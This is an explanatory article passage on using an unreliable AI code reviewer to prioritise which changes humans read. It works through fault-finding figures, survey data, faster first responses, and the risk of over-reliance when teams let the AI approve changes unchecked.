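An AI reviewer that isn't reliable enough to approve changes can still help people decide what to read. Suppose the team with 100 changes has seven hours for review instead of 50. If it picks 14 changes at random, it will find about three of the 20 faults. If it reads the 14 that the lenient reviewer rejected, it will find ten. The AI reviewer misses half the faults in this example, but it still helps people find more than three times as many faults per hour of reading.

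Teams seem to need this kind of help. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes deserve closer scrutiny. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort batches of incoming pull requests to open-source projects, and says the sorting has greatly changed how he spends his time.

Checking a specific finding can also be much quicker than reading a diff. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a concrete input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run. A person can often repeat such a test in a minute, so false alarms take less time to rule out. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a person and a model working together reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone.

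Authors also get a first response sooner. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first human review at Cloudflare was often measured in hours. An AI reviewer can point out a forgotten refund rule while the author is still thinking about the code, so the human reviewer sees a better draft. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) reports that the company's average time to merge fell by 58% after it introduced a review bot. OpenHands makes coding agents, and other changes over the same period may have contributed.

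Some teams go further and use the reviewing model to decide which changes can skip human review. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company ships most of its low-risk changes without human review. It tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review needs human review until their record improves. Gill would send changes affecting payments, access rules or database structure to an engineer who owns that part of the program.

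People may stop checking the changes that the AI reviewer accepts. Trębacz lists over-reliance among the new risks of OpenAI's system. In the example with 100 changes, the 86 that the lenient reviewer accepts still contain ten faults, or about one in nine. A team can estimate its own figure by having someone carefully read a random sample of accepted changes. If that person finds three faults in 20 changes, the AI reviewer is still useful for sorting the queue, but the team shouldn't let it approve changes on its own.
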